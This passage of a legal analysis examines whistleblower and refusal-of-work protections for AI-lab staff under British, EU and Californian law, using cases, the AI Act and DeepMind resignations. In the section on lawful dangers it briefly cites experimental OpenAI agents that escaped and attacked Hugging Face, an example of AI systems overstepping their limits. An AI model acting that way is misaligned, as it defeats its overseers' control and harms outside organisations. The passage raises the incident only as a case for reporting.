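Unlike California's laws, British law can protect a worker who tells a journalist, and it covers dangers to the public even when they are legal and far less serious than a catastrophe. European Union law gives workers better procedures and an easier burden of proof, but it mostly covers breaches of EU rules, so the protection of AI workers there depends heavily on what the EU's AI Act requires.

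### What a British worker can report

The *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998* added whistleblower protection to the *Employment Rights Act 1996*. Parliament passed it in response to scandals and disasters in which, according to Lewis Silkin (2026), staff had often known of serious problems but had been afraid to speak up. The rules apply to every industry in England, Wales and Scotland.

Under section 43B, a worker's disclosure qualifies for protection if she reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and that it tends to show at least one of the following:

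- a criminal offence;
- a failure to comply with a legal obligation;
- a miscarriage of justice;
- danger to the health or safety of any individual;
- damage to the environment;
- deliberate concealment of any of these.

Danger to health or safety is a separate ground for protection, so the worker doesn't have to identify a broken law. There is also no minimum number of casualties, so a tester who finds that a model gives novices accurate help with a pathogen can report it without deciding whether more than 50 people might die. The problem can be past, present or likely in the future, and it can arise in any country, whichever country's law applies.

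The word "likely" in the act may be a problem for workers who warn about improbable catastrophes. In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), a case about a suspected breach of employment law, an appeal tribunal took it to mean more probable than not. Few researchers think that any particular model will probably kill someone. A worker could answer that the test in the act is whether people are likely to be endangered, and that a serious risk endangers them even if it never materialises. This seems the better reading, but nobody appears to have tested it in a case about AI.

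She also has to disclose information. In *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal required enough specific facts to tend to show the wrongdoing or danger. She would probably meet that standard by telling a manager which test is unfinished and what the early results show, but probably not by saying only that the launch is reckless. OpenAI's GPT-4o testers, who said the model felt slightly off, would have had to explain how it might harm someone.

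Most safety staff should be able to meet the public interest test. According to Stephenson Harwood's *The UK Government's New Consultation On Whistleblowing* (2026), tribunals consider how many people the wrongdoing affects, what interests are at stake, how serious the wrongdoing is and who is responsible. A worker with a grudge can still qualify for protection, though MyLawyer's *What qualifies as disclosure?* says a tribunal can cut her compensation by up to 25% for bad faith. It also says that threatening to make a disclosure isn't protected.

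British whistleblower law covers agency workers and trainees as well as employees, but it leaves out many people who are genuinely self-employed, so a freelance red-teamer may have no claim.

### Telling a manager, a regulator or the press

The conditions get stricter the further outside the employer a worker takes the information. A worker who tells her employer needs to meet only the basic test in section 43B, and an ordinary email to her manager can be enough. She can also tell a lawyer while getting legal advice.

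The next group of recipients is "prescribed persons", who are mostly regulators. The government publishes a list of them and the subjects each one handles. The worker must reasonably believe that her concern falls within the recipient's subjects and that her information is "substantially true". She generally doesn't have to tell her employer first, according to The Legal 500's *What The Government's Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform Could Mean For Employers* (2026).

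For a journalist, or anyone else outside these groups, section 43G adds several conditions. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, and she must not be acting for personal gain. One of three further things must also be true:

- she has already told her employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing;
- she reasonably believes that her employer will retaliate if she tells either of them;
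- there is no prescribed person for the subject, and she reasonably believes that her employer would conceal or destroy the evidence.

Finally, it must be reasonable in all the circumstances for the worker to tell that recipient. A tribunal considers who received the information, how serious the problem is, whether it is continuing or likely to recur, and whether the disclosure broke a duty of confidence that the employer owed to someone else. If the worker had reported the problem before, the tribunal also considers what the employer or regulator did about it. If the failure is "exceptionally serious", section 43H does not require the worker to meet any of the three alternatives, but the worker must still act reasonably.

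British law treats disclosure to an outside researcher as it treats disclosure to a newspaper. If OpenAI's three dismissed researchers had worked in London, they would have needed to show that their messages disclosed a qualifying danger or breach, and that sending them to Ryan Greenblatt was reasonable. A tribunal might more readily accept a private message to a technical expert as reasonable than a public post. But the worker has to guess, because the tribunal rules on what was reasonable only after she has lost her job.

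### Who would receive a report about AI

Britain has no regulator for frontier AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators deal with some of AI's harms but no single body coordinates them. For example, the Information Commissioner can receive a report about misuse of personal data. The Health and Safety Executive handles some dangers that work activities create for the public. Those might include a model that helps people make weapons, but the agency's inspectors are used to machinery and chemicals.

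The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, would understand such a report much better. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that the institute isn't a regulator and relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. It also doesn't appear to be a prescribed person. If it isn't, a worker who writes to it must meet the same conditions as one who writes to a newspaper. This is strange, because the institute may be the safest place in the country to send the details of a biological test.

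Members of the House of Commons are prescribed persons for the subjects on the list. An MP can question ministers and attract publicity, but can't inspect a model or delay its release.

### Section 43J and gagging terms

Section 43J voids contract terms that would prevent a protected disclosure. It applies to exit and settlement agreements as well as employment contracts, so a company can't avoid it by paying a departing researcher to sign a new non-disclosure agreement.

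The section's effect depends on who receives the disclosure. Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism can't stop a researcher from telling her manager about a danger, but it can stop her from telling the BBC unless her disclosure meets the stricter conditions. She therefore has to judge whether going to the press is reasonable before she knows whether her contract binds her. The section also sets no penalty for employers who use such terms, whereas under SB 53 an employer breaks the law merely by signing a contract with a comparable term.

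### Claims and compensation

In Britain, an employee dismissed for whistleblowing can claim automatically unfair dismissal from her first day at work, and the usual limit on compensation doesn't apply. In principle, a tribunal could compensate her for equity that would have vested if she had kept her job. It wouldn't fine the company, and she would normally pay her own lawyers even if she won.

An engineer dismissed in Britain has to show that her disclosure was the only or principal reason, whereas in California it need only have contributed. If a tribunal decides that a company dismissed her mainly because of a reorganisation and partly because of her report, this claim fails. The test is easier to meet for lesser forms of retaliation, such as a lost bonus, where the disclosure need only have materially influenced the employer (*Fecitt v NHS Manchester*, 2011).

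Tribunals also distinguish a disclosure from what the worker did to obtain the evidence. In *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), a teacher broke into his school's computer system to prove it was insecure, then reported the flaw. The Court of Appeal held that the school had disciplined him for the break-in, not for the report. An AI tester who bypasses access controls to prove her lab's security is poor could lose a claim for the same reason.

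A dismissed employee can ask for interim relief, which can restore her job or at least her pay until the full hearing. She must apply within seven days, and the tribunal must think she has a good chance of winning. This can help someone who objected in writing and was dismissed soon afterwards, but a week is very little time to find a lawyer. The deadline for an ordinary claim has long been three months, and the Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for extending it to six.

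### Proposed British reforms

Kate Dearden, the responsible minister, conceded in November 2025 that the framework "may not be operating as effectively as intended" (Dearden (2025), in *Disclosure of Information*). The government opened a consultation on 12 October 2026 that closes on 8 January 2027 (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (2026), *Whistleblowing*). Littler Mendelson expects a government response later in 2027, so the current law will apply for some time (Littler Mendelson (2026), *UK Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform*).

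One question in the UK government's consultation is whether the listed kinds of wrongdoing cover AI's risks to public safety, national security and critical infrastructure, according to Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026). The existing category of danger to health or safety already covers most risks to public safety. A new category would be more useful for a weakness that could disrupt banks or government systems without breaking a law or physically endangering anyone.

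Some of the procedural proposals would probably help AI workers more. The government may drop the "substantially true" requirement for reports to regulators, and it asks whether telling a trade union official should count as a protected disclosure in its own right. The National Law Review's *UK Government Publishes Consultations on Whistleblowing and Employment Status* reports that employees might also get 14 days to seek interim relief, and that private employers with 50 or more staff might have to maintain reporting procedures or face civil penalties. In *Whistleblowing Reform* (2026), Slaughter and May doubts that compulsory procedures would change much, because most large and medium-sized companies already have them.

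The consultation also covers rewards for people who report economic crime to the Serious Fraud Office, but few AI safety concerns would qualify.

None of this would give AI workers a regulator to report to. The government told those it consulted that it saw no need for an independent body to help whistleblowers, which campaigners have proposed to Parliament several times since 2020. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further in November. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, they want a bill in the next session that creates protected channels for AI whistleblowers and a regulator with power to pause training and stop releases. A regulator with that power could act on a warning before a release.

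### The EU Whistleblowing Directive

Directive 2019/1937 sets minimum standards that each EU country must write into its own law. It protects people who learn of a breach of EU law through their work, including contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff. A freelance red-teamer is therefore much better protected in the EU than in Britain or California. The directive also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of her report.

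The breach must fall within a listed area, such as product safety, data protection or the environment. The worker needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that the directive covers it, but her motive doesn't matter. She can also report a breach that hasn't happened yet if it is very likely to happen.

Private employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. They have seven days to acknowledge a report and a further three months to tell the worker what they have done or plan to do about it. A worker may instead go straight to an outside authority, which has the same deadlines, except that in justified cases it can take six months rather than three. These deadlines prevent a company from ignoring a report indefinitely, but they are too long to help a worker stop a launch planned for the following week.

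An employee can speak publicly if she has reported to an authority, with or without telling her employer first, and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. She can skip these steps if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She can also skip them if reporting to the authority would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. Releasing a dangerous model's weights looks like a good example of irreversible damage, because nobody can recall them once others have copied them.

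The directive's burden of proof is especially helpful to workers. Once a worker shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, the court must presume that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it acted for properly justified reasons. In California, she would have to prove that the report contributed to her dismissal. EU countries must also offer interim relief and full compensation, and nobody can waive these rights by contract.

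Much depends on national law. EU countries had until December 2021 to adopt the directive's rules, and many were late. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Germany to pay €34 million for its delay. Some countries protect more than the directive requires. Irish law treats danger to health or safety as a separate ground for protection, much as British law does, and French law covers threats to the general interest. *Whistleblowers to be asked to share their views* (Loughlin, 2026) reports that the Irish government is consulting whistleblowers on how its system works in practice.

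### Article 87 and the AI Office's reporting tool

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, extends the directive to breaches of that act and has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments adopted this year, postponed many duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone Article 87 or the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models.

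Workers at such a company can therefore already report breaches of its legal duties. If a model poses what the act calls systemic risk, its provider must test it with up-to-date methods, assess and reduce the risk, and report serious incidents. An engineer could argue that skipping a biological test breaches these duties even if her lab never published a promise to run it. Under SB 53, her case would depend much more on the wording of the lab's own framework.

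A whistleblower's protection from dismissal comes through national law. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu, which explains the EU's AI Act, warns that some countries may be slow to extend their whistleblower rules to the act and advises people to get help before reporting. A country whose statute lists the relevant EU laws by name may need to add the AI Act to the list.

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened a reporting tool in November 2025. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), employees, contractors, shareholders and managers of AI companies can use it in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. The office should send a first reply within 7 to 14 working days and feedback within three to six months. Anyone who used the tool before August 2026 did so without the protection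 that Article 87 now gives.

The AI Act whistleblower tool covers providers of general-purpose models and certain other systems that the AI Office supervises directly, according to Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*. People with no professional connection to the company can use a separate complaint tool, described in CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*. Under the directive, a report to an EU body counts as a report to an outside authority, so a worker may later be free to speak publicly if the AI Office ignores the report.

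### Lawful dangers, internal models and military work

The directive is weaker than British law when dangerous conduct breaks no rule. Its definition of a breach does include lawful conduct that defeats the purpose of an EU law, so a researcher might argue that a lab had followed the AI Act's wording but left the public exposed to the risks the Act was meant to reduce. That is harder to prove than that the lab skipped a required test, and she would be better protected in Ireland or France, where national law is broader.

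The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that models developed and used only for scientific research remain outside it after this year's changes. An engineer in Paris who saw experimental agents escaping, as OpenAI's did before they attacked Hugging Face, might therefore have had no breach of the AI Act to report, though she could perhaps have relied on cybersecurity law. Britain's health and safety ground applies to internal models too, but escaped agents that threatened only other companies' computers might not endanger anyone's health, so a worker in London would do better to report a likely computer crime.

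Staff employed outside Europe can send information to the AI Office, because the act covers foreign companies that sell models in the EU. But an engineer in San Francisco who did so would still depend on American law if her employer dismissed her. SB 53 doesn't list the AI Office as a recipient, and section 1102.5 covers only breaches of American rules. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets refers to federal, state and local officials, so it may not cover documents she sends to Brussels. She would be safer taking the same facts to California's attorney general. British law protects few people who work abroad, since they generally need a strong connection with Britain and its employment law.

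The largest gap in protection is for military and intelligence work. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the directive doesn't override national rules on classified information. In Britain, a disclosure doesn't qualify for protection if making it is a crime, and the Official Secrets Act 1989 can apply to government contractors as well as civil servants. A DeepMind engineer who objected to a classified project would need legal advice before describing it to anyone outside the company.

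### The colleague in London

In the skipped-test example, the colleague in London has a good claim to protection as soon as she tells her manager, in writing, that the lab will launch before the biological test is finished. If the early results are worrying, she can report a danger to health or safety. She can also report that the lab is about to break California law, because section 43B covers foreign legal duties and breaches that are likely to happen. The lab therefore couldn't argue in its defence that it hadn't launched yet, as it might against the engineer in San Francisco. It also wouldn't matter if a British subsidiary employed her while the Californian parent made the decision.

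If her manager overrules her, she has no obvious regulator to turn to. She could write to an MP if her concern fits one of the listed subjects. She could also contact the AI Security Institute or the EU's AI Office, but British law would probably treat either as an ordinary outsider, so she would have to meet the stricter conditions.

She already meets one of the conditions for talking to a journalist because she told her employer first. The imminent launch and the grave possible harm also help her case. A tribunal would consider whether she gave the lab time to respond and why she chose a newspaper over a public body. Her case would be much stronger if she revealed that the test was unfinished without disclosing its questions or results.

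An employee who refuses to sign the release without explaining why has disclosed nothing, so whistleblower law won't help her. If the lab dismisses her for making a report, she has seven days to apply for interim relief.

### Britain, the EU and California compared

| | Britain | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees, agency workers and some others, in any industry | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors and shareholders | SB 53: covered employees of frontier developers. Section 1102.5: all employees |
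| What they may report | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, and dangers to anyone's health or safety | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act. Some countries add lawful dangers | Breaches of state or federal law. SB 53 adds specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risks |
| To whom | Employer, legal adviser or prescribed person; others on stricter conditions | Internal channel, national authority or EU body | Managers, some colleagues and government authorities |
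| Press disclosure | Protected if reasonable and further conditions are met | Protected if an authority fails to act, in an emergency, or if reporting to an authority would be risky or futile | Not protected |
| Main remedy | Uncapped compensation; interim relief if sought within seven days | Compensation and interim relief under national law, with retaliation presumed | Court injunction and legal fees under SB 53; damages through other claims |

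## The right to refuse harmful work

Whistleblower law protects reporting, so an engineer who declines to sign a release without reporting anything has to rely on other rules. Those rules are narrower, mainly because a refusal withholds labour that the employer is paying for. A mistaken refusal can hold up a project, which is more disruptive than investigating a mistaken report. Courts are also wary of letting one employee decide what a company makes.

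Court cases about refusals also differ from those about reports, in which the two sides usually argue about why the worker lost her job. The company may readily admit that she lost it for refusing, and the dispute is then about whether she had a right to refuse. That depends on whether she refused to break the law, to endanger herself, to endanger other people, or to do lawful work that she thinks is wrong.

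### Refusing to break the law

Workers have the most protection when they refuse to do something illegal. Subsection (c) of the California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024) bars employers from retaliating against employees for refusing to take part in an activity that "would result in" a breach of a statute or regulation, whether or not they also report the activity.

An employee who refuses work has to be right that it would break the law, so an honest mistake can defeat their claim. Subsection (b), which covers reports, requires only reasonable cause to believe that somebody broke the law, but subsection (c), which covers refusals, doesn't contain those words. In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), a California appeals court held that the employee must identify the activity and the law, and that the judge then decides whether the activity would have broken that law.

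If the employee is right, the burden of proof favours her. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022) cites *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), in which California's Supreme Court settled how judges should assess such claims. Wallen Lawson, who sold paint, said that his supervisor had told him to tint unpopular paint the wrong colour so that a shop would have to sell it at a discount. He refused, reported the scheme and later lost his job. The court applied the same burden of proof that SB 53 now uses, so he had to show only that retaliation contributed to his dismissal. An employee who wins can recover damages, legal fees and a penalty of up to $10,000, which is paid to her rather than to the state.

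She can usually also sue for dismissal against public policy. *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield Co* (1980), in the Supreme Court of California, concerned Gordon Tameny, who had worked for the oil company Arco for 15 years and managed its relations with petrol stations around Bakersfield. He alleged that Arco had pressed him to bully independent dealers into cutting their prices to a level it chose, which would have been criminal price-fixing. He refused, and Arco fired him, recording the reason as incompetence.

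Arco accepted that an employee could sue over such a dismissal, but argued that he could sue only for breach of contract. The court ruled that Tameny could sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs, because every employer has a legal duty not to make crime a condition of employment, whatever the contract says. This made him eligible for punitive damages, which aren't available for breach of contract. One judge dissented because he thought only the legislature should create exceptions to at-will employment.

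*Tameny* was about a crime, and an AI developer's breach of a safety duty is often only a civil matter, but later cases have gone further. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co* (1998), the Supreme Court of California called the rule a narrow exception but allowed a claim by an aircraft parts inspector who had objected when his company shipped parts that had failed inspection. He could rely on federal aviation safety regulations. The policy behind a claim must be important to the public and come from a constitution, a statute or regulations made under a statute, so a company's own rulebook isn't enough by itself.

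British law reaches a similar result through the employment contract, which obliges an employee to follow only lawful and reasonable orders. In *Morrish v Henlys* (1973), a driver refused to go along with a manager's false entries in the fuel records, and the court found his dismissal unfair. To bring that claim, he had to have worked there long enough to qualify.

### Refusing danger to oneself or to other people

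Under a federal workplace safety rule, American employees can refuse a task if a reasonable person would fear death or serious injury and there is too little time to get an inspector. They must act in good faith, have no reasonable alternative and, where possible, ask the employer to fix the problem first. The US Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980). Two maintenance workers had refused to walk on a wire screen above a factory floor, less than two weeks after a colleague fell through it to his death.

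This rule could help an electrician at a data centre, but it does little for someone testing a model at a desk. California's version extends to hazards to colleagues but, like this rule, doesn't cover hazards to the public.

A few industries have rules that protect people who refuse to endanger others. American truck drivers can refuse to drive a vehicle if they reasonably fear that its condition will seriously injure them or the public and the employer won't repair it. Railway workers responsible for inspecting equipment can refuse to authorise its use if it presents an imminent danger of death or serious injury and there isn't time to remove the danger another way. They must also have told the railway, where possible. An AI tester would need almost exactly this right. Congress could copy it, but would have to define "imminent" differently for AI models.

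Of existing laws, Section 740 of New York's Labor Law comes closest to protecting an engineer who refuses harmful work, because it covers refusals as well as reports and includes dangers to the public that break no law. An engineer in New York could therefore refuse to approve a dangerous but lawful launch, and an honest, reasonable mistake wouldn't defeat her claim. California has no equivalent, since SB 53 doesn't mention refusal.

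British law may protect an AI engineer who refuses to work on a release she thinks is dangerous. Under section 100 of the Employment Rights Act 1996, an employer can't dismiss an employee for taking appropriate steps to protect herself "or other persons" from a danger she reasonably believes is serious and imminent. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef had refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat, and an appeal tribunal held that "other persons" included the customers. A tribunal could treat people endangered by an AI release the same way. But the chef's customers would have eaten the chicken that day, while the engineer would have to explain how a model that might help somebody make a weapon months later is an imminent danger. The lab would probably also argue that she should have left the decision to others.

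### Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical

One of the best-known American judgments on refusing harmful work is the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), which arose from a company researcher's refusal on safety grounds. Grace Pierce, a doctor employed at will, directed research on therapeutic drugs at Ortho. In 1975 she was the only doctor on a team developing loperamide, a liquid diarrhoea medicine for infants, children and elderly people.

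The proposed formula contained saccharin, a sweetener whose safety was then in dispute. The whole team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States, and might have developed one with less saccharin in about three months. In March, apparently after an instruction from the marketing division, everyone except Pierce decided to go ahead with it. The next step was to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test the drug on people.

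Pierce objected in writing and then told her supervisor that continuing would violate her understanding of the Hippocratic oath. He took her off the project and asked her to choose another. Her salary wouldn't have changed, but she felt the company was demoting her, and by her account he also criticised her competence and productivity. She resigned the next day and sued.

The trial judge dismissed her claim without a trial, an appeal court revived it, and the state's highest court dismissed it again. That court assumed for the appeal that the dispute over loperamide was the only reason she had lost her job. It also accepted, for the first time, that an employer in New Jersey can't fire an at-will employee for refusing to do something that would violate a "clear mandate of public policy". The employee must point to a specific expression of that policy in legislation, regulations, court decisions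 or, sometimes, a professional code of ethics. A code that serves only the profession's own interests doesn't count, and neither do the employee's personal morals.

Pierce failed this test. She said saccharin was controversial, not that it was harmful, and her lawyer conceded that she didn't intend to prove it dangerous. The oath's general promise to do no harm didn't specifically forbid research that involved no tests on people. The FDA also had to approve any tests on people, so she couldn't have hurt anyone by continuing to work. The majority said the case would have been very different if the FDA had refused permission and Ortho had insisted on going ahead.

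They also worried that if she won, "chaos would result", because a single doctor's conscience could determine whether research continued. They added that nothing in their opinion restricted an employee's right to refuse work she believed was unethical, but she could lose her job for refusing if no clear public policy supported her.

Justice Pashman agreed with the new rule but thought Pierce should have had a trial. The court had only just announced the test, so she had not had a chance to gather evidence to meet it. He pointed to more detailed medical codes, including the Declaration of Helsinki, under which doctors should avoid research on people unless they are satisfied that its hazards are predictable. The majority replied that Pierce hadn't relied on any of them. Pashman's argument seems stronger, since a plaintiff can hardly know which codes to cite before a court has said that they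 matter.

An AI engineer who refuses to continue because a test is unfinished is in a similar position to Pierce. She doesn't know that the model is dangerous, and her manager may reasonably think it isn't. She can improve her chances by naming the rule that the work would break and by bringing evidence of harm as well as of disagreement. Her argument is better than Pierce's in one respect, because the majority relied heavily on the FDA's power to stop human trials, and no American agency has to approve a frontier model before its release. But the lack of such an agency also leaves her with fewer specific rules to cite.

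New Jersey's legislature later went further than the court. Its Conscientious Employee Protection Act of 1986 protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity she reasonably believes is illegal or incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy on health or safety. She still has to identify such a mandate, but the law protects her even if she is reasonably mistaken about whether the work violates it.

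### What professional codes add

*Pierce* allows some codes of ethics to count as public policy, so the requirements of the engineering codes matter. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computing, tells its members in its 2018 code to avoid harm, evaluate the risks of their systems thoroughly, report signs of danger, and take extraordinary care with machine learning. The code of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) puts the public's safety first and requires prompt disclosure of factors that might endanger it. A joint code for software engineers, which the two societies approved in the late 1990s, is closest to the skipped-test example because it states that engineers should approve software only if they have good reason to believe it is safe and has passed appropriate tests.

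The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has even stricter rules, which forbid engineers from signing plans that fall short of applicable engineering standards. If an employer insists, the engineer must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project.

These codes describe fairly well what a conscientious tester would do, but they give her little legal protection. State conduct rules for licensed engineers often resemble the NSPE code. An engineer who breaks them can lose her licence, so she can tell an employer that the law forbids her to sign. Software staff almost never have a licence. The national council that runs American engineering exams introduced a software exam in 2013 and dropped it after 2019 because only 81 people had taken it. The ACM can expel members, but nobody needs to be a member to work at an AI lab. A court could therefore easily treat the ACM's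 code as only the opinion of a private association.

The codes are also general, so "avoid harm" has the same weakness in court as the Hippocratic oath. If the ACM published a standard that specified the tests a model must pass before release, an engineer could cite a much more definite rule, particularly if a state wrote that standard into law.

### Lawful work and conscience

An engineer who objects to a lawful military contract can't use any of these rules. In Britain she might instead argue that her employer discriminated against her because of a philosophical belief. The Equality Act 2010 protects such beliefs from the first day of employment, with no cap on compensation.

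*Grainger v Nicholson* (2009) set the test for which beliefs qualify. Tim Nicholson, head of sustainability at a property company, claimed that it had made him redundant because he believed that people were causing a climate catastrophe and had a moral duty to prevent it. An appeal tribunal held that this could be a protected belief. To qualify, a belief must:

- be genuine;
- be a belief, not an opinion based on the information currently available;
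- concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour;
- be reasonably serious, coherent and important;
- be worthy of respect in a democratic society and compatible with other people's dignity and rights.

Pacifism would almost certainly qualify as a protected belief, but the view that a model needs another week of testing would not, because it's an opinion that new results could change. In *McClintock v Department of Constitutional Affairs* (2007), a magistrate who didn't want to place children with same-sex couples lost partly for this reason, as he had based his objection on a lack of evidence about the children's welfare. A belief that nobody should build machines more intelligent than people falls in between, and no tribunal appears to have ruled on it.

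A belief that qualifies for protection doesn't automatically excuse an employee from a task. An employer can apply a general rule, such as requiring engineers to work on any contract that needs them, if the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. In *Ladele v Islington* (2009), a registrar who refused on religious grounds to conduct civil partnerships lost her claim. A large AI company might find it harder to justify punishing a pacifist for refusing a task if it could easily have moved her to another team.

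American law has a narrower equivalent. Employers with at least 15 staff must accommodate religious practice unless this would impose substantial costs on the business, a standard the Supreme Court tightened for employers in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023). Federal guidelines extend this protection to moral beliefs that a person holds as strongly as others hold religious ones, but not to political opinions. A Quaker engineer could reasonably ask for a transfer away from weapons work, but a colleague who objected only on political grounds, such as opposition to the government's foreign policy, probably couldn't insist on one.

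Medical staff have a more direct right to refuse work. Under the Abortion Act 1967, nobody in England, Wales or Scotland has to take part in an abortion if they have a conscientious objection, unless it is necessary to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury. They don't have to show that their view is correct or that the procedure is unlawful. In the United States, the Church Amendments of 1973 and 1974 protect health workers who object at institutions that receive certain federal funds. One provision covers research as well as treatment, so Pierce might have used something like it if federal money had paid for her project.

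But these clauses have limits that would matter in AI. In a 2014 case about two Glasgow midwives, the UK Supreme Court held that the Abortion Act excuses staff only from hands-on participation, not from supervising others or arranging rotas. An AI clause with similar wording might cover the engineer who adapts a model for a weapon but not the person who approves the schedule. In 2010 a US appeals court held that a nurse couldn't sue under the Church Amendments over an abortion she said her hospital had forced her to assist in, because Congress had left enforcement to the government. The clauses also rely on everyone being able to identify the procedure in question, which is harder with a general-purpose model. It may serve a hospital and an army at once, so someone who improves its reasoning helps both.

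### Two refusals at Google

In June 2018, Bloomberg reported that a group of influential engineers in Google's cloud division had refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates one customer's computers from others. The feature would have helped Google compete for sensitive military contracts, and the company postponed it. The engineers had refused a task that the contracts depended on and that few others could do quickly. Their refusal delayed Google's military business but did not end it. Google later sold an air-gapped version of its cloud, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models for classified work.

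Sofia Liguori, the research engineer who broke Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism, responded to that agreement by individually refusing to work. She had joined in 2023 to work on AI for routing electricity more efficiently. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she started to question her role when she learned of Project Nimbus, Google's contract to supply cloud computing and AI to Israel. The day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, she stopped working by taking sick leave and holiday.

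Leave allowed her to withhold her labour without openly disobeying an instruction, but only while it lasted. Copying this tactic is also risky. Distress over their work can make employees ill, but an employer may discipline somebody who claims sick leave while well.

Liguori's last day was 20 October. She told Steinhorn that she had lost the motivation to do her daily work, and she was concerned that the military contracts didn't require enough human oversight of automated decisions to kill. In her resignation letter, quoted in Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* (2026), she wrote that no ethical principle could be taken seriously if the company operated this way. She also no longer believed that its technology would do more good than harm. According to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing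 ethical concerns*, Google told the BBC that it checks public-sector contracts against its policies and AI principles, which include human oversight and respect for international law.

*Why I left Google DeepMind* describes how another researcher sent a proposal for limits on military use to the chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who did not act on it before Google signed. The researcher then resigned.

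A right to refuse particular tasks might not have kept either of them. Liguori had joined to work on power grids, and she objected to what the company was doing with technology that many teams had built. Moving her to a peaceful project wouldn't have resolved that objection.

### How a contractual right could work

Employees who want to avoid particular tasks could get a contractual right to refuse them. The *Pierce* judgment left employees free to sue over the express terms of their contracts, so this right could protect refusals that no statute covers. DeepMind staff have asked for an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds as part of their union campaign, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

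A workable clause would first define the work it covers, which might include weapons, mass surveillance, and the release of a model before the company has finished the tests it promised. The worker would give written notice of the task she objects to and her reason, preferably before the project starts. She would have to show that her objection was sincere, but she would not have to persuade her manager that it was right. The company would then have perhaps two weeks to move her to comparable work, while she continued her other duties.

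An employee who refused would keep her pay, grade and vesting schedule, and her manager couldn't mention the refusal in a performance review. An independent arbitrator could settle disputes. The clause would also need an exception for emergencies. If AI agents have escaped and are attacking another company, an engineer who knows how to stop them shouldn't be able to walk away until someone else can take over.

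Companies will object to the cost. If six of the 200 people on a project refuse, and each transfer wastes two months of a $300,000 salary, the total cost is $300,000, which is very little for a frontier developer. Refusals would cost more if those six were the only people who could do the work. A company can reduce this risk by asking people about their objections before assigning them to a project, although managers might then quietly keep objectors off the best projects.

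Some people would use the right to escape a dull task or a difficult manager. Requiring a written reason and offering a transfer without a promotion would remove much of the temptation. Sincere objections that make a product more dangerous are harder to deal with. An engineer might refuse to build safeguards because she regards them as censorship, and a clause that covers every moral objection would have to protect her. A fixed list of accepted objections could exclude hers, but the company and its staff would have to agree on what belongs on it. Such a list seems better for safety work, since the main purpose of that work is to protect the public.

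Critics of refusal often point out that the company could also replace everyone who refuses with someone more willing. To limit the damage, the clause could require the company to tell its board how many people had refused each project and why, without naming them. The board would then learn that nine specialists had declined to work on a release even if a tenth had agreed.

A paid exit might work better for people who object to the whole company. French journalists have had one since 1935. If a newspaper's character or political direction changes enough to harm their honour or moral interests, they can resign and still receive the compensation due after a dismissal. An AI lab could similarly let staff keep part of their unvested equity if they left after it dropped a published commitment, such as a ban on weapons work. Resignations would cost the company more, which would give it a reason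 to keep the commitment.

### The engineer's refusal to sign

In the skipped-test example, the engineer in San Francisco has no such clause, so she must rely on section 1102.5(c). She has a good case under it, because launching without the promised test would breach SB 53. If the release can't go ahead without sign-off, signing would be taking part in that breach. Subsection (c) covers activity that would result in a violation, so it applies even before the launch. If the lab dismisses her, it should lose, provided she has read the framework correctly.

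She would not meet that condition if the framework let an outside evaluator's test replace the lab's own, or contained an exception that her manager properly used. Subsection (c) would then not protect her refusal, even if her mistake was reasonable. If the framework never promised the test, she would be in much the same position as Pierce. A claim under *Tameny* would probably succeed or fail with the statutory one, though it could add punitive damages. No court has yet decided whether SB 53 expresses a policy fundamental enough to support a *Tameny* claim.

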